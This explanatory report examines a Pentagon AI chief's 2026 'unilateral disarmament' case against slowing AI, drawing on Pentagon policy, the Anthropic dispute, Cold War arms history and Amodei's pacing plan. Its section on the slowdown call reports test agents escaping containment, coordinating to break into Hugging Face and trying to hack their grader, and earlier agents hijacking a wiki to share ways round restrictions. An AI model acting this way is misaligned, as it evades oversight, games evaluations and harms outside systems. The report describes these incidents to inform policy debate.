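# Cameron Stanley's "unilateral disarmament" argument against slowing AI

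## Stanley, the Pentagon's AI office and its policy before September 2026

Cameron Stanley is the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. On 23 September 2026 he rejected calls to slow the development of AI, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Unilateral disarmament means giving up weapons without requiring a rival to do the same. Stanley spoke less than two weeks after the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, while President Trump was preparing to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A slowdown means that companies deliberately take longer to develop more capable frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Stanley's comparison reflects the fear that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead,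 which is how far its best AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months.

By then Stanley had been in the job for eight months. His instructions throughout had been to get AI to the military faster, and he had little say over how fast anyone built it.

### Stanley's career and his office

Stanley graduated from the US Air Force Academy and began his career as an Air Force lieutenant in the 2000s, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). He later worked for defence contractors, including Booz Allen Hamilton, and held posts at US Southern Command and in the Pentagon's intelligence office, where he helped start and then ran Project Maven. The project began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to spot threats in drone video. He then worked briefly at Amazon Web Services as a national security technology lead before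 returning to government in January 2026.

Stanley brought Maven's working method with him. In March he told an audience of contractors that his team would aim for about 80 percent of the performance it wanted, hand the tool to soldiers, and fix whatever they complained about. He wanted the department to deliver new AI tools in a few months, rather than the two or three years they had sometimes taken.

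Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the appointment in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days to define measures of how quickly it was deploying AI, and promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Pentagon's AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which dates from 2022. It runs the department's shared data platforms, contracts with AI companies and gives military and civilian staff access to their models. It reports its progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Its strongest formal power is over data. Any part of the department that refuses a CDAO data request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.

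Private companies build the frontier models that the office deploys. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Together, the four contracts are worth at most $800 million, while frontier AI companies raised more than $120 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanley. Judging by these contracts, the Pentagon is a small customer, and the companies decide whether to speed up or slow down the next model.

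### The January strategy

Hegseth set out his goals for the office in a memorandum dated 9 January, which the Department of War (2026) released three days later. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to serve as examples, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI |
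| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster and better simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrence postures with pressure that changes over time |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give all staff access to leading AI models |
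| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A standard method for deploying agents in office work |

(An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps with little supervision.)

Two of Hegseth's purchasing rules became important later. The first required new models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release. The second required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, so suppliers could no longer write their own limits into the terms. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and had Michael set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

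Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk for the Pentagon than "imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. His judgement was about adoption, meaning how quickly the military takes up existing models. Someone could agree with all of it and still want companies to develop the next generation more slowly. In September Stanley was talking about development, which the January memorandum barely covers.

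### GenAI.mil and its users

The project that most Pentagon staff have encountered is GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI models in a secure setting. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up saying "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on workers' screens, and people in at least one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

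Use grew quickly. Michael put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December. Stanley put the number of GenAI.mil users at more than 1.2 million in May, and Michael put it at 1.5 million in June. On 31 August the department announced 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about three million.

The 80,000 appear to be users of any kind of AI across the department, so the growth from 80,000 to 1.7 million partly compares two different things. The later figures most naturally mean the total number of people who have used the platform at least once. In June Michael said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day", but DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* gives the same number simply as people who use the platform. Both can be right only if practically everyone who has tried the platform uses it every day. The 1.5 million is almost certainly the total, and the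 number of daily users must be lower.

A count of users also doesn't show how much the tool helps. Michael's examples were job descriptions and reports to Congress, where he thought a draft that once took 200 hours of staff time might take five. But an anonymous official told Vincent for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, as in four hours on government systems. The official also complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although Stanley had told Congress in May that the platform had already deployed more than 60,000.

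The Pentagon also fell short of its 30-day rule. Hegseth had said in January that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, but it arrived on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department's own slow delivery did a lot to keep most Pentagon staff behind the frontier in mid-2026.

### Stanley's testimony in May

Stanley gave his fullest account of the policy on 14 May, to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) opens with the war against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. The Maven Smart System, the descendant of Project Maven, had in his account helped US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. (Michael said in June that people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI advised on when to strike.)

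Stanley's first lesson was that the department should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. Companies had spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which his office could not match. But it could buy faster, and it had cut the time to award one type of contract from years to as little as 45 days.

The AI Arsenal programme was a partial exception. The Pentagon was seeking close to $30 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, and under it would build its own computing centres in three sizes. The largest, of 100 megawatts or more, would be able to train foundation models (large general-purpose models) on classified data. Stanley said these centres were still to come, but if the Pentagon builds them, it will be a developer as well as a buyer.

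Stanley cited estimates that the Chinese state had put $150–300 billion into energy and computing for AI over recent decades, against tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. The comparison is lopsided because it leaves out private money. American private investment in a single year exceeded the top of the Chinese range, according to a figure Stanley had given a few pages earlier. He gave no figure for Chinese companies. He claimed more broadly that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding", and that rivals could win only by controlling the infrastructure on which AI depends. He did not argue in the statement about whether companies should develop frontier models faster or slower.

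### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the CDAO awarded Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025. The Pentagon and Anthropic began to disagree that autumn, when the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

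Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the military had no interest in either use, and that no company could "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, called Anthropic's two limits "reasonable", as O'Brien reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (2026).

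On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. By law that term covers the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed that ban to work on defence contracts.

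The Pentagon did not remove Claude immediately after announcing that it would. Stanley said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic tools used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department's removal deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product in their systems by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

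Five days before that date, on 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the record held no evidence that Anthropic could reach into a model once the Pentagon was running it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. It also had a second designation, under a different law, which Anthropic was challenging separately in Washington, and on 3 September Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", in the words that Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) quotes. A week later he told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. (On 25 September a federal appeals court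 upheld the blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).)

The affair suggests that the Pentagon sometimes put other priorities ahead of speed. Hegseth's strategy called for the latest models and also for models without suppliers' restrictions. When these demands conflicted, the Pentagon gave up a model that its own secretary had praised and spent more than six months replacing it. Michael concluded instead that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company supplied the model.

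### The two June directives

In June, Trump signed two documents that bear on both speed and caution. The first was Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

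The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days later. It requires agencies to make the best frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies must also test the systems they adopt and ensure they are reliable and "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance with AI and gives Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Legal and AI experts told Breaking Defense (2026) that other clauses reflect the Anthropic dispute. Under these clauses, no company may have the ability to switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy.

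Commentators disagreed about whether the new policy was more or less cautious. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), saw a "more cautious, custodial stance", and attributed it partly to evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards and to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) took the opposite view, as its title suggests. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), considered the promises on civil liberties lip service. Much of the disagreement comes from what the policy was compared with. Klare compared the directives with Trump's own hands-off policy of 2025, which was indeed less careful, while Small Wars Journal compared the memorandum with the Biden-era one it replaced.

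On either reading, the caution applies to testing, release and use. Neither document limits how fast a company may train a more capable model, and the executive order states that its frontier-model section does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release such a model.

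## How "unilateral disarmament" passed from nuclear weapons to AI

The phrase "unilateral disarmament", which Stanley used in September, became common in Britain in the late 1950s. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and had to decide whether to keep them as long as the Soviet Union kept its own. That November, the writer J. B. Priestley proposed in *Britain and the nuclear bombs* (1957) that Britain announce it was finished with the bomb and would reject nuclear warfare in all circumstances. He argued that the move had to be "unilateral" because doomsday might arrive before the nuclear powers agreed on anything. The essay and readers' letters about it helped start the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which held its first public meeting in February 1958.

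Priestley admitted that Britain would lose its bargaining power and have no deterrent against a nuclear threat. But he thought it had little to lose, because it was the weakest of the three nuclear powers, was too small and crowded to survive a nuclear war, and could not afford to keep up. "Our bargaining power is slight; the force of our example might be great", he wrote. His argument was for a country that had already fallen behind, so it applies poorly to the United States, which leads in AI. A leader has more to lose by stopping, although other countries may also pay more attention to what it does.

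Aneurin Bevan, the Labour Party's foreign affairs spokesman, had told the party's conference that autumn that smaller countries would run to Washington or Moscow if Britain gave up the bomb. Priestley replied that the world had already split into two camps, and that Britain had joined one when it let American bombers use its airfields.

Labour voted for unilateral disarmament anyway, on 5 October 1960. The largest trade unions carried the vote against the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, as The Press (1960) reported. Gaitskell promised to "fight, and fight, and fight again", and the party reversed the decision a year later, according to the New Statesman's *Hugh Gaitskell, 1960* (2010). He had called the unilateralists "neutralists, pacifist, and fellow travellers", in the words that Challinor (1960), in *Zigzag*, quotes. (A fellow traveller was someone who sympathised with the Communists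 without joining them.)

TIME's *Bunch of Neurotics* reports that Gaitskell told a group of demonstrators to go to the Kremlin and "tell Mr. Khrushchev to ban his bomb". His serious objection was that the campaigners could put pressure only on their own government, so any success would weaken only one side. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead", a play on the slogan "better red than dead".

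Supporters also had doubts about the word. In 1965 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz complained in *Unilateral Initiatives* that unilateralism had become a slogan, and that people cared more about belonging to the movement than about reaching disarmament. Labour again promised to give up Britain's nuclear weapons at the 1983 and 1987 elections, lost both, and dropped the policy in 1989. By then politicians mostly used "unilateral disarmament" to accuse an opponent of being naive.

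### Disarming, freezing and slowing

Priestley wanted Britain to give up weapons it already had. A freeze is a smaller step, because a country keeps its weapons and only stops building more. A country can also slow the development of new weapons, for example by not testing new designs, which leaves its existing arsenal as large and usable as before.

An AI slowdown belongs to the last type. If American companies slowed down tomorrow, GenAI.mil would still offer the same models, the Maven Smart System would still work, and nobody would give up anything they already have. So "disarmament", taken literally, is the wrong word for what the AI companies' leaders proposed.

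The comparison makes more sense as a claim about relative strength. If a rival keeps improving its weapons, an arsenal that stays the same becomes relatively weaker every year. Priestley made a similar point about the bomb when he wrote that "one 'ultimate weapon' succeeds another", although he concluded that Britain should leave the race. The effect of an AI slowdown would depend on how long it lasted and how quickly China's developers advanced in the meantime.

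Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as the quick and total dismantling of an arsenal, whatever the other side does. He contrasted it with unilateral arms limitation, in which a country restrains itself and often states publicly what it will do if anyone takes advantage. A one-sided AI slowdown with a published condition for ending it would fit the second definition, and Gaitskell's objection would have less force against it.

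### Osgood's small first steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed the best-known plan for acting first without disarming, which he named "Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction", or GRIT. He had published the idea by 1960 and set it out fully in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

In the arms race as Osgood saw it, each side answered every hostile move with one of its own, and each answer confirmed the other side's fears. But this also meant that both governments watched each other closely and responded fast, so a peaceful move might draw a peaceful response. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) describes a talk at Harvard in which he suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases as one such move.

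He set strict conditions for a first step. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1960), in *The Case for Unilateral Disarmament*, quotes six of them:

- It should put the side taking it at a clear military disadvantage, but not a crippling one.
- The opponent should clearly see it as reducing the threat from outside.
- It should not increase the danger to the home territory of the side taking it.
- The opponent should have an obvious matching step available.
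- The side taking it should announce it in advance, and widely.
- It should not depend on a prior promise to reciprocate.

If the opponent responded, the next step could be larger. If not, Osgood wanted the small steps to continue for a long time, because an opponent might think the first one was a trick. He recommended a "measured response" to a hostile move, the Harvard nuclear-policy scholar Matthew Bunn writes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023).

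Fromm favoured complete unilateral disarmament, but he accepted that neither superpower would agree to it soon, so in practice he recommended Osgood's steps, which he called a "very limited concept of unilateral disarmament". By 1960 the phrase could mean scrapping an entire military or closing a single base, so an opponent could attack a limited proposal as if it called for total disarmament.

Horowitz doubted that the "policy of extreme rationality" favored by Osgood and his allies could work when governments were under stress and acting irrationally. He also pointed out that many workers depended on arms production for their jobs. An AI slowdown would have more trouble meeting Osgood's conditions, because a rival would find it harder to see that a laboratory is working more slowly than that a base has closed.

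### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both continued testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, and the Soviet government accepted within a week. Both sides hurried through more tests in the autumn, and by early November all three countries had stopped. They had signed no treaty and had no right to inspect one another.

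In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union replied that it would not test again until another country did, as TIME reported. France, which had no part in the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. It carried out 31 in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, which the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts at 58 megatons, though later estimates are closer to 50. The Soviet Union must have prepared for this while it was still promising not to test, and Hook cited the preparations as proof that disarmament needed controls. The United States began testing again two weeks later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, but it did not test in the atmosphere until 25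 April 1962. President Kennedy spent part of that time trying to negotiate, so the delay doesn't show how unprepared the Americans were.

The moratorium is the closest of the Cold War cases to an AI slowdown, because it held back new weapons and left existing ones alone, and it favours Stanley's side. Before the Soviet Union broke it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department had argued that it delayed weapons development and put national security at risk, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union then chose when to end the moratorium, and was ready when it did.

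Still, for most of that time this was a coordinated halt, in which each country stopped because the others had. Its collapse shows that an unsupervised agreement can break down, which is as much a problem for coordinated slowdowns as for one-sided ones. The Soviet Union also broke it openly.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He gave up little by making this offer, because the last American series of atmospheric tests had ended the previous November and underground testing continued. Bunn notes that his staff had also consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand.

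The Soviet government let its citizens hear the speech on the radio and printed it in full. Within ten days the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Over the following months Washington and Moscow each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs. They did not negotiate these cuts in detail or verify them.

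Historians differ over how much of this was due to Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy's initiative drew on GRIT, and said earlier, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Kennedy may have read the book without telling Bundy, but on this evidence it is safer to say that events fitted Osgood's theory than that he caused them.

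The thaw had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study Clinton St. Quarterly summarises, thought it had gone so well that it made Washington uncomfortable. The Soviet Union had begun making its own offers, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching.

The case counts against any general claim that a rival will exploit whoever moves first, because the Soviet Union matched the American step and signed a treaty within two months. The case is a much weaker precedent for slowing AI, because weapons development hardly slowed. Both countries moved their tests underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

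### Biological weapons, 1969–92

President Nixon went further on 25 November 1969, when he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons altogether, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging a type of weapon that poorer countries could afford.

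The Biological Weapons Convention followed, opening for signature in April 1972 and taking effect in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

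This case helps Stanley's side more than any other. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons, and its main rival promised to do the same but cheated for about two decades. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of the main Soviet organisation for these weapons, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991. Nixon's step therefore failed Osgood's test of being clear to the opponent, at least for some of the Soviets who mattered.

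Nixon had misjudged Soviet intentions, but the cheating did not leave the United States defenceless, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Whether the country could withstand a similar misjudgment about AI depends on how much military power comes from having the best model, and on whether anything else could make up for having a weaker one.

### The reductions of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced his reductions on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. He withdrew short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, apart from a small force in Europe, and had most of them destroyed. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied on 5 October with reductions of similar scale, and Russia added to them after the Soviet Union broke up.

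Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever. He was writing to persuade President Biden to try something similar, but his account of what each side promised is not in dispute. The two governments did not agree on any inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises.

This case counts against Stanley's argument, since Bush acted before he had an agreement and got a large response within eight days. But it did not involve a close race. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments worried that it might lose control of its warheads, so Gorbachev had reasons of his own to reciprocate.

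American presidents acted first in 1963, 1969 and 1991, and each time they gave up something the country could spare. Stanley's supporters can fairly answer that the country cannot spare its best AI models. The record gives less support to their stronger claim that acting first is always a mistake. The United States kept its military position despite the Soviet biological programme, the worst breach of the four.

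### From weapons to AI

The Pentagon used the same reasoning, but not the phrase, in its response to the first well-known call for an AI pause. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many researchers signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, responded to the letter at an intelligence conference in St. Louis on 24 May.

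Sherman acknowledged that some people wanted developers to spend six months "taking a knee", and his answer was "No", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. He said neither the Defense Department nor the intelligence agencies would do it. He argued that a pause risked handing leadership in AI to China or Russia, and that the United States could develop the technology responsibly without one.

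Sherman's objection applies to a pause that only Americans observe, but the letter's signatories wanted one that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify. He could reasonably have replied that the signatories had no way to bind a Chinese company. The letter was also about developing new models, which the Pentagon left to companies.

By the summer of 2026 senior officials were comparing AI with nuclear weapons outright. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported his remark and described limits to the comparison. Only governments held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, while private companies build AI and sell it to the public.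 The bomb's basic technology has changed little in 80 years, but developers update many of the leading AI models every week.

In the same story, a senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting down the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and was testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks.

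The official meant giving up a tool that the government was already using, not slowing research on future models. Priestley's critics had meant something similar. The threat to Mythos came from the Pentagon's own ban on Anthropic's products, so the official was using the phrase to criticize Hegseth's policy in August, a month before Stanley used it to defend the Pentagon's position on a slowdown.

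## The call for a slowdown and the first official replies, 8 to 22 September 2026

Fifteen days before Stanley spoke, an AI researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. In a second post, he said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives toned this down for the press. The first post had 172 million views by 17 September, according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

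Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". As Mok points out, such a number is a personal estimate. There are no past cases from which to calculate it. But both men knew the companies from the inside, and Hubinger had little to gain by publicly agreeing with a colleague who had just resigned.

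Critics of the AI companies could also point to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an August investigation that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to swap tips on getting around restrictions.

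The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But because outsiders investigated it, it is better evidence than Coxon's posts that a leading company can lose control of its agents during a test. It provides much less evidence about the end of the decade.

The first official reply came on 10 September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a defence industry conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He described the result as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. He thought the free market could reduce the harms, as could collaboration within the industry and with the government.

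Michael addressed why people were afraid but left open whether they were right to be. He was responding to a warning, as nobody had yet published a plan. Amodei published one two days later, and collaboration across the industry was a large part of it.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons for saying so now.

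One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Amodei said that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he did not show how he had arrived at those dates. He added that every company should behave as though the incident had happened to it, because milder versions had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

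In 2023, Amodei did not support the call for a pause, and the Pentagon's John Sherman also rejected one. Amodei now explained that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, and researchers can learn from watching them do it.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

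| Step | Who has to take part | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier AI company; Anthropic committed itself at once, without waiting for others | None directly; outsiders can check what a company is doing |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress |
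| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments, together with authoritarian ones | Possible limits worldwide, if each side can check the others |

The evaluators would come from independent organisations such as METR and would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan reports that at Anthropic they could publish their findings without the company editing them. This step matters to the other two because it provides verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

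Amodei wrote that companies should take long enough to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He did not specify how fast development should go, though he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment.

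In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Anton Leicht said the industry first had to agree on what "paced" development was. It might mean stopping at certain levels of capability, limiting how much computing power goes into new models, or changing how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because a company could keep within a limit on computing power and still move fast if its researchers found more efficient methods. After that, the companies would need a way to judge who was complying, and then a government willing to bind anyone who refused.

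Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague, considered such tools essential but said the science of verification was at an early stage and nobody yet knew what was technically possible.

### China in the plan

Amodei agreed with the administration that staying ahead of China was important. He cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to support his view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and he thought China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore limited how much the democracies could slow down. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his position, they can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.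 A larger slowdown could let the Chinese projects pass the American companies.

If the lead were six months, for example, American companies could delay reaching the next level of capability by up to six months without falling behind the Chinese, though a full six-month delay would eliminate their lead.

The cap is hard to combine with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for, because a delay that long fits under it only if America's lead is at least as long or China slows down too. Amodei wanted to lengthen that lead by holding China back. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery out of Chinese hands, and to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the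 outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that these measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

"Unilateral disarmament" only partly describes the proposal. The only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let evaluators in, and a company can do that while training models as fast as before. The third step is by definition a coordinated slowdown. The second is harder to classify. American and allied companies would slow down together, but Chinese companies would be free to carry on, so "unilateral" is accurate as a description of countries but not of companies.

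"Disarmament" is a poor description of Amodei's proposal, because he wanted to stay ahead of China throughout and to cut off its supply of chips while American companies took more time. His second step is closer to what Horowitz called unilateral arms limitation.

A supporter of Stanley's phrase could reply that the cap works only if Americans know how large their lead is, and they might discover too late that they had overestimated it. The companies also have no power over export controls. If they slowed down and the government then allowed the chips to be sold to China anyway, their lead would shrink and nobody would be rebuilding it. These are reasonable objections to the second step, but they don't apply to the first.

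Bauschard criticized the plan from the other side. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and trained soldiers to turn it into military power. He also thought Amodei contradicted himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then, when discussing China, assuming that the same systems would obey whichever government owned them. Finally, he cited a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI. In that case, a large American lead would make conflict more likely.

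The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard makes it out to be, since a person can reasonably worry both that AI will obey the wrong government and that it will obey no one. But Amodei claimed too much for American companies. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", although an American company's failure to prevent one of those risks had prompted his essay.

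### Who endorsed what

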